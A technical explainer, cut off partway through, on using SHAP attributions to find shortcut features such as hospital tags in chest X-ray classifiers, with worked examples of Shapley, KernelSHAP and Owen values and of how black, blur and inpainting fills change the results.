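# Using SHAP to find shortcut features in trained classifiers, and how the choice of masking changes the result

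## Shortcut features and what an attribution is supposed to reveal

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods, and a software library of the same name, for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to a model's prediction. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in 2017. For an image, the methods hide some regions, record how the model's output changes, and combine the results of many such trials into one number per region. One use of SHAP is to search for shortcut features, which are input features that predict the label in the training data but have no stable connection with what the label means. A typical example is a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Hidden regions have to be filled with something, and the choice of fill can change the numbers.

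### What a classifier outputs and what its accuracy leaves out

An image classifier computes a score for each category from the pixel values, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. With several categories, the formula (the softmax) raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A yes-or-no question needs only one score s, and the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Scores of 0, 2 and 4 give probabilities of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. Raising the score from 0 to 2 therefore adds 0.38 to the probability, but raising it by another 2 adds only 0.10. As a result, an explanation of the score and an explanation of the probability can give the same image region different weight.

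Neither number comes with an explanation. Instead, developers usually test the classifier by setting aside a random part of the labelled images before training and counting how many of these it gets right afterwards.

A radiologist can diagnose cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, from a chest X-ray by comparing the greatest width of the heart with that of the chest cavity (*Have We Learned to Explain?*, 2021). Suppose a classifier is trained to detect the condition, and most of its positive training images come from one hospital, whose staff put a small text tag in the corner. The tag is a marker, a visible artefact that may or may not serve as a shortcut. *Attri-Net* (2024) set up this situation on purpose by adding the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays with enlarged hearts from the CheXpert collection. The text was then legible in the image that the paper's model produces to summarise what counts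 as a positive case.

Test accuracy can miss a shortcut. Suppose a test set has 500 images of enlarged hearts and 500 of normal ones, with the tag on 450 of the enlarged and 50 of the normal. A rule that looks only at the tag gets 450 + 450 = 900 images right, or 90%. Suppose a rule that measures the heart also gets 90%. At a hospital that never uses the tag, the tag rule calls every heart normal and so misses every enlarged one, while the heart rule does about as well as before.

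A developer who already suspected the tag could find the fault in the original test set. Among the 50 untagged enlarged hearts, the tag rule classifies none correctly and the heart rule perhaps 45. But the developer has to think of splitting the images by tag, and the test set needs enough images where the tag and the diagnosis disagree. It would have none if every enlarged heart carried the tag and no normal heart did.

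Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the general account of shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions. Such a rule fits the training data and works on new data from the same distribution, but stops working when the distribution shifts. Their example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned location. Shape would also have solved the training task, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The training data doesn't show which of these rules is the intended one,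 and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this depends on the observer.

The gap can be very large in medical images. *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) reports results for classifiers of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) trained on data in which the disease was correlated with the patient's sex. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. The ordinary network scored 0.985 on images with the same correlation, 0.805 on images without it, and 0.458, slightly worse than chance, on images with the correlation reversed. A version trained to suppress the dependence on sex scored 0.938 on images with the same correlation and 0.877 on images with it reversed. The usual test, on images with the same correlation as the training data, would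 therefore have favored the network that fails when the correlation is reversed.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, give the same warning about performance measured on data from a matching distribution. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, write that validation and test sets still often contain the same spurious correlations as the training set, so developers overestimate how well a model will generalise.

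### Where the hope in attribution comes from

An attribution gives each region of an input a number for its share in one prediction. These numbers can be shown as a colour map over the image. If the map highlights the tag but not the heart, a viewer has reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the tag, which an accuracy figure would not have revealed. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) describe this expectation in *EXSUM* for a COVID-19 classifier, where attribution would give an abnormally high score to a hospital's watermark.

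Much of the hope that attributions can reveal shortcuts goes back to LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a year before SHAP. LIME divides an image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random subsets of them and records the classifier's probability for each altered copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. A large positive coefficient means that the patch's presence tends to raise the probability. SHAP also uses masked copies and recorded outputs, but it estimates each region's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all orders in which the regions could be revealed.

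Ribeiro and colleagues made the case for LIME with a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Before seeing the LIME maps, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a feature it might be using. After seeing the maps for the same ten images, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

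The result is striking, but the case was favourable. The shortcut was large, visible and easy to name, and the two mistakes had already led nearly half the students towards it. Nobody saw maps of a sound classifier, so trust could have dropped partly because the maps or the repeated questions made students suspicious in general.

A text experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues is better evidence in one respect, because nobody had planted the flaw. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94.0% of held-out messages but only 57.3% of web pages about the same two subjects. LIME gave weight to words such as "Posting", a message-header word that occurred in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class. The researchers then removed many such words and trained a second classifier, which did worse on the held-out messages (88.6%) but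 better on the web pages (69.0%). Most lay people who compared explanations of the two side by side picked the classifier that generalised better.

Later tests were less encouraging. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) trained a classifier on images of dogs in front of a bamboo forest and birds in front of a sky, then showed people attribution maps of its predictions. The participants did not convincingly reject this classifier, although they did reject classifiers with other kinds of fault. Delzer and Bender report a related problem with SpRAy, which clusters large numbers of attribution maps to find groups of images that a model classifies using different strategies. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex and when very few images lacked the shortcut.

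Maps of regions also cannot explain every prediction, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. If a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", the presence or absence of patches cannot explain the prediction, because no patch is responsible for it.

### Three claims about a marker

People who see a bright tag on an attribution map tend to conclude that the classifier is using the tag as a shortcut. This conclusion combines three claims that need different evidence: the map highlights the tag, the classifier relies on the tag, and the tag is spurious.

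To check whether the map highlights the tag, one outlines the tag, adds up the attribution inside the outline and compares it with the attribution in the rest of the image. A single image is not enough, because a shortcut is a pattern in how the classifier treats tagged images in general. Zhou and colleagues show how badly a generalisation from one case can fail. In a film review that a language model had classified as positive, the word "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48. If this generalised, more strongly positive words would have values at least as high, but only 3.1% of them did across the data. A range that covered 90% of them would have to run from −0.01 to 1, which is too wide to be informative.

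A classifier relies on a feature if its output changes when only that feature changes. To test this for the tag, one can paste the tag into the corner of an untagged X-ray, run the classifier again and compare the two probabilities. If the probability of an enlarged heart rises from 0.20 to 0.85, and something similar happens across a few hundred patients, the classifier relies on the tag. Adding the tag is a cleaner test than removing it, because removal requires the experimenter to choose what fills the space behind it.

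A bright tag on the map does not guarantee such a change. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that attribution methods can give false alarms by pointing to a spurious signal that the model does not rely on.

People easily merge the claims when retelling them, as with a well-known pneumonia classifier. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on pooled X-rays from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia in 34.2% of its images and the other in 1.2%. The network reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same pool and 0.815 at a third hospital system, though the second figure is imprecise because it rests on only 39 pneumonia cases (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885). Ranking the pooled images by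 hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861. Within each of the two original hospital systems, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network had an AUROC of only 0.805 and 0.733.

That is good evidence that the pneumonia network drew on signs of where an image came from. Geirhos and colleagues, and many others after them, illustrate this with a heatmap that highlights a metal token technicians lay on the patient. But the heatmap comes from a second network, which Zech and colleagues trained to tell the hospitals apart, so it does not show that the pneumonia network relied on the token. The second network did not need the token either, because on average 36 of an image's 49 subregions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

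Measurements on a classifier cannot show that a feature is spurious, because that depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious when it links the label to a feature that whoever sets the task has not named as relevant. Under its definitions, a shortcut exists only once a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. For example, the water behind a waterbird is spurious if the task is to recognise the bird by its body, but relevant if the task is to classify birds by habitat, even though the pixels and the classifier could be the same in both cases.

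Judging whether the X-ray tag is a shortcut requires knowing how it got there. A tag that names a room, and that goes with enlarged hearts only because one hospital supplied most of the positive images, is an accident of data collection. A tag that reads "PORTABLE", however, carries real information about how ill someone is, because doctors order portable scans for patients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its correlation with enlarged hearts may well hold at other hospitals. A classifier that relied on it could therefore pass a test on outside data, which is the mark of a sound rule under the definition by Geirhos and colleagues, and still be of little use to a doctor who already knows that the patient is in bed. Zech and colleagues raise the same worry about chest tubes, which treat a collapsed lung and therefore appear in many X-rays labelled with one. Deciding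 whether to call such features shortcuts requires knowledge of the medicine and of what the classifier is for.

A SHAP map directly shows only which regions the attribution highlights. Its value in a search for shortcuts depends on whether a region's attribution tracks the classifier's reliance on that region, and on how much the map changes with the fill, the pixels that replace a masked region. Black pixels cleanly remove a tag of white letters from the dark corner of an X-ray. Over the heart, the same black produces an off-distribution input, an image unlike anything the classifier saw in training, and the classifier's output on it may have little to do with the heart. A patch copied from another patient's X-ray looks more natural, but it will sometimes replace the tag with another tag in the same place.

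## How Shapley values are estimated for the regions of an image

Suppose an analyst has chosen a fill and divides a tagged X-ray into three regions: the tag (T), the heart (H) and the lungs (L). A set of regions left visible in one masked copy is a coalition. The value function v gives the classifier's output for each coalition, with the fill in place of everything else. In this example the output is the probability of an enlarged heart:

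| Visible regions | none | T | H | L | T, H | T, L | H, L | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Revealing the whole image raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.90. The tag accounts for most of this increase, but a region's effect depends on what is already visible. Revealing the heart raises the probability by 0.10 when the image is blank and by 0.20 when the tag is already visible.

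### The formula and the three-region example

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total in 1953, for players who share the winnings of a cooperative game. Applied to an image, it reveals the regions one at a time, credits each region with the change in output when it appears, and averages over all possible orders. Three regions have six orders:

| Order of revealing | Tag | Heart | Lungs |
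|---|---|---|---|
| T, H, L | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| T, L, H | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| H, T, L | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| H, L, T | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| L, T, H | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| L, H, T | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.617 | 0.167 | 0.017 |

The averages are the Shapley values. The same calculation can be written as a sum over coalitions. For n regions, the value of region i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ],

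where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the regions of S come before i. For the tag, the formula gives 1/3 × 0.60 + 1/6 × 0.70 + 1/6 × 0.60 + 1/3 × 0.60 = 0.617, as in the table.

Shapley values are the only way to divide the total that satisfies four axioms. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) states them for the inputs of a model, with linearity in place of additivity. Each axiom has a concrete meaning for an image.

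The *efficiency* property means that the values add up to v(all) − v(none), the difference between the classifier's output on the image and its output on the fill alone. This difference is 0.80 here. If the classifier gave a completely filled image a probability of 0.85, the values would add up to only 0.05, even if the classifier relied heavily on the tag.

Under *symmetry*, two regions get equal values if, for every coalition that lacks both, adding one has the same effect as adding the other. If an X-ray has the same tag in two corners and the classifier treats the corners alike, both tags get the same value.

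Under the *null player* property, a region gets zero if it never changes the output in any masked copy, including very unnatural ones. In the example, hiding the lungs in the complete X-ray doesn't change the output, but the lungs still get 0.017 because they add 0.10 in the one coalition where the heart is visible and the tag is hidden.

Shapley values are *additive*. If a hospital averages the probabilities from two classifiers, a region's value for the average is the average of its values for the two classifiers. Values computed for the classifiers' scores can't be averaged this way to get values for the averaged probability, because the formula that converts scores to probabilities is not linear.

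A Shapley value of zero does not prove that a region has no effect, because increases in some coalitions can cancel decreases in others. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give an example where the effects nearly cancel. A sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, each symptom raises the score by 5 if it is added first and lowers it by 3 if it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average of these two effects, 1, which does not show how large they are or that they have opposite signs.

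### Why exact values are out of reach, and how sampling orders helps

The formula uses every coalition, so an exact calculation needs the classifier's output on all 2ⁿ coalitions of n regions. Three regions need 8 model calls, and 20 regions need about a million. A common type of vision transformer divides its input into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, and using each of the 196 patches as a region would need about 10⁵⁹ calls.

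Permutation sampling uses a random sample of orders instead of all of them. For each order, it starts with every region masked, reveals the regions one by one, and records the model's output after each step. It credits each region with the change in output when that region is revealed, then averages each region's changes over many orders. With n regions, the first order takes n + 1 model calls, and each later one takes n − 1, because the outputs for the fully masked and the complete image are already known.

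With only two orders, the estimate depends a lot on which two are sampled. If they are (H, T, L) and (H, L, T), the tag gets 0.65, the heart 0.10 and the lungs 0.05. The value for the lungs is then three times its exact value and half the value for the heart. If the orders are (T, H, L) and (L, T, H), the tag gets 0.60, the heart 0.20 and the lungs 0. The values in both estimates add up to 0.80 because the changes within each order always do, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual values are accurate.

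The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of random orders. For the lungs, it is 0.026 with two orders and 0.004 with a hundred. Halving it from there would take four hundred orders.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same 2017 paper, estimates all the values together by regression. Like LIME, it fits a linear model that predicts the output from which regions are visible:

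g(S) = φ₀ + the sum of φᵢ over the regions i in S.

LIME's weights for the masked copies are a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values if the regression has no penalty term and each coalition gets the weight

π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty and the full coalition the denominator is zero and the weight infinite. The regression has to fit these two exactly, which fixes φ₀ at v(none) and makes the other coefficients add up to v(all) − v(none).

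In the example, all six remaining coalitions have a weight of 2 / (3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3, which makes the solution easy to find by hand. The first step is to average what each region adds to the blank image and what it adds as the last region. The tag adds 0.60 both times, the heart 0.10 and 0.20, and the lungs nothing, so the averages are 0.60, 0.15 and 0.00. These add up to 0.75, but the constraint requires 0.80. The best fit divides the missing 0.05 equally among the regions, giving 0.617 for the tag, 0.167 for the heart and 0.017 for the lungs.

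With many regions, the analyst fits the regression to a sample of coalitions. Coalitions that show very few or nearly all of the regions get the most weight. With 196 patches, the coalitions that show a single patch have about 49 times as much total weight as those that show exactly half. If an analyst draws coalitions in proportion to their weight, about one in six shows only one patch or hides only one. Unlike LIME, KernelSHAP gives nearly blank copies as much weight as nearly complete ones, so a classifier's behaviour on mostly masked images strongly influences the result.

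Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP on two decision trees, one using 10 features and one using 3 of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times and found that KernelSHAP needed fewer model calls than sampling feature orders to reach the same accuracy. For handwritten digits, they used 50,000 masked copies of each image.

Shapley values are harder to estimate for larger images. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, ran KernelSHAP on 100 photographs divided into 196 patches. Even with a refinement that samples coalitions in pairs, it took 300,000 to 1.2 million model calls per image to converge, or between 30 minutes and 2 hours. Their method trains a second network to output the values directly, so each explanation takes very little computation. These estimates had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the converged values for the correct class.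 KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 calls to become equally accurate, or 40,000 with the refinement. Training the second network took most of a day for a set of ordinary photographs and two and a half days for a set of bone X-rays, so the method saves time mainly when there are many images to explain.

More recent work on images, including a 2026 study described below, often uses only 100 to 1,000 calls per image. It needs so few because it organises the regions into a tree, which also changes the quantity it estimates.

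### The partition explainer

The SHAP library's partition explainer cuts the image in half, then cuts each half in half, and so on down to single pixels. Each cut is parallel to an edge of the image and divides a rectangle across its longer side. The cuts produce a tree in which the two halves of each rectangle are siblings.

The tree limits which coalitions the method considers. When it evaluates a region, the region's sibling is either completely visible or completely hidden, as is the sibling of every larger rectangle that contains the region. The region's average contribution over these cases is its Owen value, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen. The library's developers also call these Winter values, for instance in SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*.

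In the three-region example, let the first cut separate the tag from the heart and lungs, and the second separate the heart from the lungs. The tag adds 0.60 to the blank image and 0.60 when the heart and lungs are both visible, so its value is 0.60. The heart has four cases, with the tag and the lungs each visible or hidden. It adds 0.10 in one of them and 0.20 in the other three, which makes 0.175. The lungs get 0.025. Other trees give other results:

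| Method | Tag | Heart | Lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, no tree | 0.617 | 0.167 | 0.017 |
| First cut separates the tag | 0.600 | 0.175 | 0.025 |
| First cut separates the heart | 0.625 | 0.150 | 0.025 |
| First cut separates the lungs | 0.625 | 0.175 | 0.000 |

All four rows are exact, and each adds up to 0.80. The differences between them are small here, but extra model calls will not remove them. According to SHAP's documentation, the tree ensures that a group of related features gets the credit it would have had as a single unit. This helps with a tag only if the whole tag belongs to one branch. If the tag lies across the middle of the image, the first cut may split it.

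Calculating all the Owen values for an image divided into 64 equal tiles takes 2,732 model calls, compared with 2⁶⁴ for Shapley values. The number of calls grows with the square of the number of regions, so treating each pixel as a region is still unrealistic. An image of 224 × 224 pixels would need on the order of 2.5 billion calls.

The partition explainer therefore works with a limited number of evaluations. It keeps splitting the region with the largest total value until it has used them up, then spreads each remaining region's value evenly over its pixels. Suppose it stops after the first cut in the example, which separates the tag from the heart and lungs. The heart and lungs together have a value of 0.20. If they are equally large, each gets 0.10, which is four times what the lungs would get after one more cut.

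This strategy can miss a small shortcut. If a rectangle contains a tag that raises the probability and some tissue that lowers it by a similar amount, its total is close to zero and the explainer may never split it. Even without such cancellation, isolating a small feature takes many model calls. A tile of 28 × 28 pixels in a 224 × 224 image takes six cuts and 128 calls, including those for the blank and the complete image, and each further cut doubles the number of calls.

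SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition explainer* recommends 300 to 500 evaluations. A comment in its code gives the number as 500, but the command below it sets the limit to 100, so anyone who copies the code without noticing gets a much coarser map than they expect.

### Variants that use gradients or propagation rules

DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP use the internal workings of the neural network instead of hiding regions, and they use reference images in place of a fill.

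DeepSHAP builds on the earlier method DeepLIFT. It runs the network on the X-ray and on a reference, compares each unit's activity in the two runs, and passes the difference in output backwards through the layers. For example, some units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If such a unit's input is −1 for the reference and 3 for the X-ray, its output rises from 0 to 3 while its input rises by 4, so each increase of 1 in the input gets a credit of 0.75. Multiplying these factors from layer to layer gives a number for every pixel. Lundberg and Lee note that the approximation treats the input features as independent and the network as linear.

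GradientSHAP blends the X-ray with a reference image in a random proportion and calculates how sensitive the output is to each pixel of the blend. It multiplies this sensitivity by the difference between the X-ray and the reference at that pixel, and averages the results over many blends and references.

Both methods are fast, but they can give different answers from methods that mask regions. Some studies that report on "SHAP" test only one of these variants. Their results are weak evidence about KernelSHAP or the partition explainer, and do not show the effect of filling masked regions differently.

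### How the size and shape of regions change the answer

Suppose the boundary between two tiles runs through a tag, and either half is enough to trigger the classifier. The output is 0 when both halves are hidden and 1 otherwise. Whichever half is revealed first raises the output from 0 to 1, and each half comes first in half of the orderings, so each tile has a Shapley value of 0.5. Removing one tile at a time gives both tiles a value of 0, because the other half still triggers the classifier. If one tile had covered the whole tag, both methods would have given it a value of 1.

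Shapley values therefore handle duplicated evidence better than removing single tiles does, but they divide the credit among the duplicates, so each tile may get little. In the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Suppose an image has 49 tiles, any one of 36 could raise the output from 0 to 1, and the other 13 had no effect. Each of the 36 would get about 0.03, and the map would show a faint tint over most of the image even though the classifier identified the hospital with complete certainty.

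Two halves of a tag also get 0.5 each if the classifier needs both, in which case removing either half lowers the output from 1 to 0. Shapley values alone cannot distinguish this case from the one where either half is enough, but comparing them with the effect of removing single tiles can.

Dividing one region can also change the values of others. If the tag in the three-region example is split into two tiles, either of which has the full effect on its own, each tile gets a value of 0.308. The heart's value rises from 0.167 to 0.175 and the lungs' value falls from 0.017 to 0.008, although the classifier, the image and the fill are unchanged. If a tile is so large that it contains both the tag and part of a shoulder, it gets a single value, and the map cannot show which of the two is responsible for it.

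On bone X-rays, Covert and colleagues compared their Shapley estimates with attributions computed by removing single patches. They hid random sets of patches and checked whether the attributions of the hidden patches predicted the drop in probability. The correlation was 0.71 for the Shapley estimates and 0.31 for single-patch removal. Part of this gap may come from a difference in masking, because they computed the single-patch attributions by setting pixels to zero but ran the check on a network they had adapted to ignore missing patches.

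The regions need not be rectangular. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, AAAI 2026) replaces the partition explainer's straight cuts with a tree of regions that follow the content of the image. The method starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring regions with the lowest score, which is based on the merged region's colour range, area and perimeter. Small patches of uniform colour therefore tend to merge first. The method then works down the tree as the partition explainer does, splitting the region with the largest total value.

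Rashid and colleagues compared the two trees in seven experiments with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 model calls. The experiments covered photographs, faces and defective hazelnuts, and the models included convolutional networks and vision transformers. They measured how quickly the output changed as they revealed or hid pixels in order of importance, and how well the most important pixels matched an outline of the object. The tree that followed the image did consistently better on these measures than the tree that used straight cuts. With 100 calls, it already beat most of the other methods.

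They also showed 20 people four images each and asked them to rank maps from four methods by how well the maps helped them understand a prediction. The new method came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM (which uses a network's internal activations and gradients) in 33%, LIME in 10% and the partition explainer with straight cuts in 6%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks for finding shortcuts. A map should match the outline of the object only if the classifier relies on the object. A correct map of the husky classifier would highlight the snow and score poorly. Covert and colleagues left out such measures because the measures test what a model should depend on. Rashid and colleagues reply that all methods faced the same conditions, but a tree that follows colour edges will tend to produce object-shaped regions whatever the classifier relies on. People may also prefer tidy outlines without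 being able to tell whether they are correct.

Two parts of the study avoid the problem with outlines. One experiment used an artificial model whose output was the visible share of the object, so the outline was the right answer by construction. The tests that reveal or hide pixels do not use an outline. Together they make a good case that following the image saves model calls when the relevant area has clear edges. However, none of the seven experiments involved a planted shortcut. The method should have less of an advantage when a shortcut has no edge to follow, such as a scanner's slight darkening of one side of the image.

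### Sampling error and dependence on the fill

Using more orders, coalitions or splits brings an estimate closer to the exact Shapley values for the chosen value function, but it does not show whether filling the masked regions differently would change those exact values.

Suppose the analyst in the three-region example switches to patches from other patients' X-rays, half of the patches that replace the tag also contain a tag, and, for simplicity, nothing else changes. With everything hidden, the average output is now halfway between 0.10 and 0.70, or 0.40. The heart alone gives 0.55, the lungs alone 0.40, and the two together 0.60. The outputs for coalitions that include the tag stay the same.

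The exact Shapley values are now 0.308 for the tag, 0.183 for the heart and 0.008 for the lungs. The tag's value has halved from 0.617, although the classifier responds to a tag the same way as before. Both values are exact, so more sampling would not remove the difference.

Lundberg and Lee's proof that Shapley values are unique also applies only after someone has decided what the model receives in place of a hidden region. Their definition uses the model's average output given the visible features, and they approximate this average with simpler replacements.

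To measure sampling error, an analyst can repeat permutation sampling or KernelSHAP with different random draws and see how much the values vary. Fills drawn at random from other images add some variation, which shrinks as the analyst averages over more fills. With a fixed fill and the same budget, the partition explainer makes the same cuts and returns the same map each time, so the analyst has to raise the budget and check whether the large regions split into smaller ones with different values.

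## Ways to fill a masked region, from black pixels to generated content

A network built for 224 × 224 colour images needs a red, green and blue value for every pixel. Its first layer usually consists of filters that multiply the values in a small neighbourhood by fixed weights and add up the products. Leaving a pixel out of this sum is the same as setting its values to 0, which represents a particular colour. If the network takes raw brightness values, that colour is black. Many developers first subtract the average colour of the training data, so 0 represents that average, which is a medium grey for the photographs in ImageNet.

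Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, conclude that the only option that works for every model is to put artificial values in place of the hidden ones. The exceptions they give are decision trees and transformers, whose structure allows inputs to be missing. For other networks, a masked copy follows the formula

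masked copy = (1 − m) × image + m × fill,

where m is 1 at hidden pixels and 0 at visible ones.

This example uses a row of seven pixels from an X-ray, with brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The three pixels in brackets belong to a bright tag, and the tissue on both sides brightens steadily from left to right.

| Fill for the tag | Resulting row |
|---|---|
| None (original) | 10, 20, [200, 210, 200], 60, 70 |
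| Black | 10, 20, [0, 0, 0], 60, 70 |
| Mean of the whole row | 10, 20, [110, 110, 110], 60, 70 |
| Blur over five pixels | 10, 20, [128, 138, 148], 60, 70 |
| Linear interpolation | 10, 20, [30, 40, 50], 60, 70 |

For images, the SHAP library can fill a masked region with a fixed array of pixel values, a blur of a chosen size, or the output of one of two interpolation methods, "inpaint_telea" and "inpaint_ns". Any other fill requires custom code.

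### Single colours

Filling the masked region with a single colour takes very little computation and removes everything inside the region, but leaves its outline. In the row, black leaves a dark gap with a jump from 0 to 60 at its right end, and filters that respond to edges will respond to that jump.

Filling a masked region with a fixed colour cannot remove a marker of the same colour. Suppose a hospital covers patients' names with a black bar. Filling the bar with black changes nothing, so the bar's Shapley value is zero, even if the classifier relies on the bar.

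Filling with grey or the dataset mean avoids this problem for black markers but creates it for grey ones. Some software uses the mean of the individual image instead. The attribench library, which compares attribution methods, averages each colour channel over the entire image, including the part it will hide. In the row, this gives 110, whereas the four visible pixels have a mean of 40, so including the tag makes the fill brighter. The effect is small in a complete image. A tag that covers 1% of the area and is 150 units brighter than the rest raises the mean by 1.5. Blücher and colleagues also describe a fill that draws one random colour from those in the image, which could be the colour of the tag.

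The outline of a masked region matters most when it follows the content of the image. A grey rectangle over a tag hides the text, but a grey region shaped exactly like the letters may leave them legible. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2020), Agarwal and Nguyen cut birds out of photographs along their outlines. When they filled the hole with grey, random noise or a blurred version of the bird, the bird's shape was still visible.

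The outline of a masked region can reveal much about an image's class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) marked the pixels that various attribution methods had ranked as most important in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained a network on these masks alone, without the photographs' pixel values. With the masks from one method, it reached an accuracy of almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. They also replaced some pixels in photographs with the dataset mean, and a second, very small network could identify the replaced pixels almost without error.

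Rong and colleagues examined tests that retrain a classifier on masked images, where the new classifier can learn to predict the label from the mask. SHAP does not retrain the classifier, so the classifier cannot learn to do this. But it may still respond to a bird-shaped hole much as it would to a bird.

### Blur

A blur fill replaces the masked pixels with those from a blurred copy of the image. The simplest version, a box blur, sets each pixel to the average of the square around it. A Gaussian blur gives nearby pixels more weight than distant ones.

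The blurred copy still contains the tag. Averaging over five pixels turns the row's 200, 210, 200 into 128, 138, 148, all still far brighter than the tissue on either side. Blurring removes letters and other fine detail but leaves colour, brightness and broad shapes. It also adds an out-of-focus patch, often with a visible seam at its edge.

The square must be much larger than the tag to remove the tag's brightness as well. If a tag is 40 pixels wide and 10 high, a square of 20 × 20 pixels around its centre is half tag, so half of the tag's extra brightness remains at the centre. With a square of 80 × 80 pixels, about 6% remains. SHAP takes the square's size in pixels, while attribench takes it as a fraction of the image's height.

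Blurring takes little compute because one blurred copy of the image can fill the masked regions in every coalition. But the fully masked image may still contain a lot of evidence for the class. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs with a radius of 10 pixels, the classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for random guessing. This leaves a smaller total SHAP value to divide among the regions.

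### Interpolation from the visible pixels

An interpolation fill calculates the masked pixels from the visible pixels around them, without using the original values. In the row, brightness rises from 20 to 60 in four equal steps, so the three masked pixels become 30, 40 and 50. This removes the tag without leaving an edge.

**Telea's method.** SHAP's "inpaint_telea" is named after the algorithm in *An Image Inpainting Technique Based on the Fast Marching Method* (Telea, 2004). Telea designed it to repair small damaged areas and remove text and logos from pictures, so covering a tag on an X-ray is close to its intended use. The algorithm fills the hole one pixel at a time, from the edge inwards.

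The fast marching method sets the order in which hidden pixels are filled. It calculates each pixel's distance T from the original edge of the hole by solving |∇T| = 1 with T = 0 on the edge, so T grows by 1 for each pixel's width travelled straight inwards. The method keeps a sorted list of the pixels on the border between the known and unknown areas, and always continues from the one with the smallest T.

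To fill a pixel p, the algorithm considers the known pixels q within a certain radius. It takes the brightness I(q), adds the change to be expected if the slope at q continues as far as p, and averages these estimates:

I(p) = Σ w(p, q) [ I(q) + ∇I(q) · (p − q) ] / Σ w(p, q).

The weight w is the product of three factors. The first is the cosine of the angle between the line from p to q and the direction in which the filling advances, so pixels straight ahead or behind count more than those off to the side. The second is 1 divided by the squared distance between p and q. The third is 1 / (1 + |T(p) − T(q)|), which is larger when p and q are at similar distances from the edge. For a hidden pixel next to a straight edge, the visible pixel directly beside it gets a weight of 1 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. The pixel two further out on the same line gets 1 × 1/9 × 1/4 = 1/36, 18 times smaller.

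Once the algorithm has filled p, it treats p as known, so the values deep inside a hole depend on other filled values. In a colour image, it fills each colour channel separately. In the example row, the visible brightness rises by 10 per pixel on both sides, so every visible pixel gives the same estimates, 30, 40 and 50, whatever the weights.

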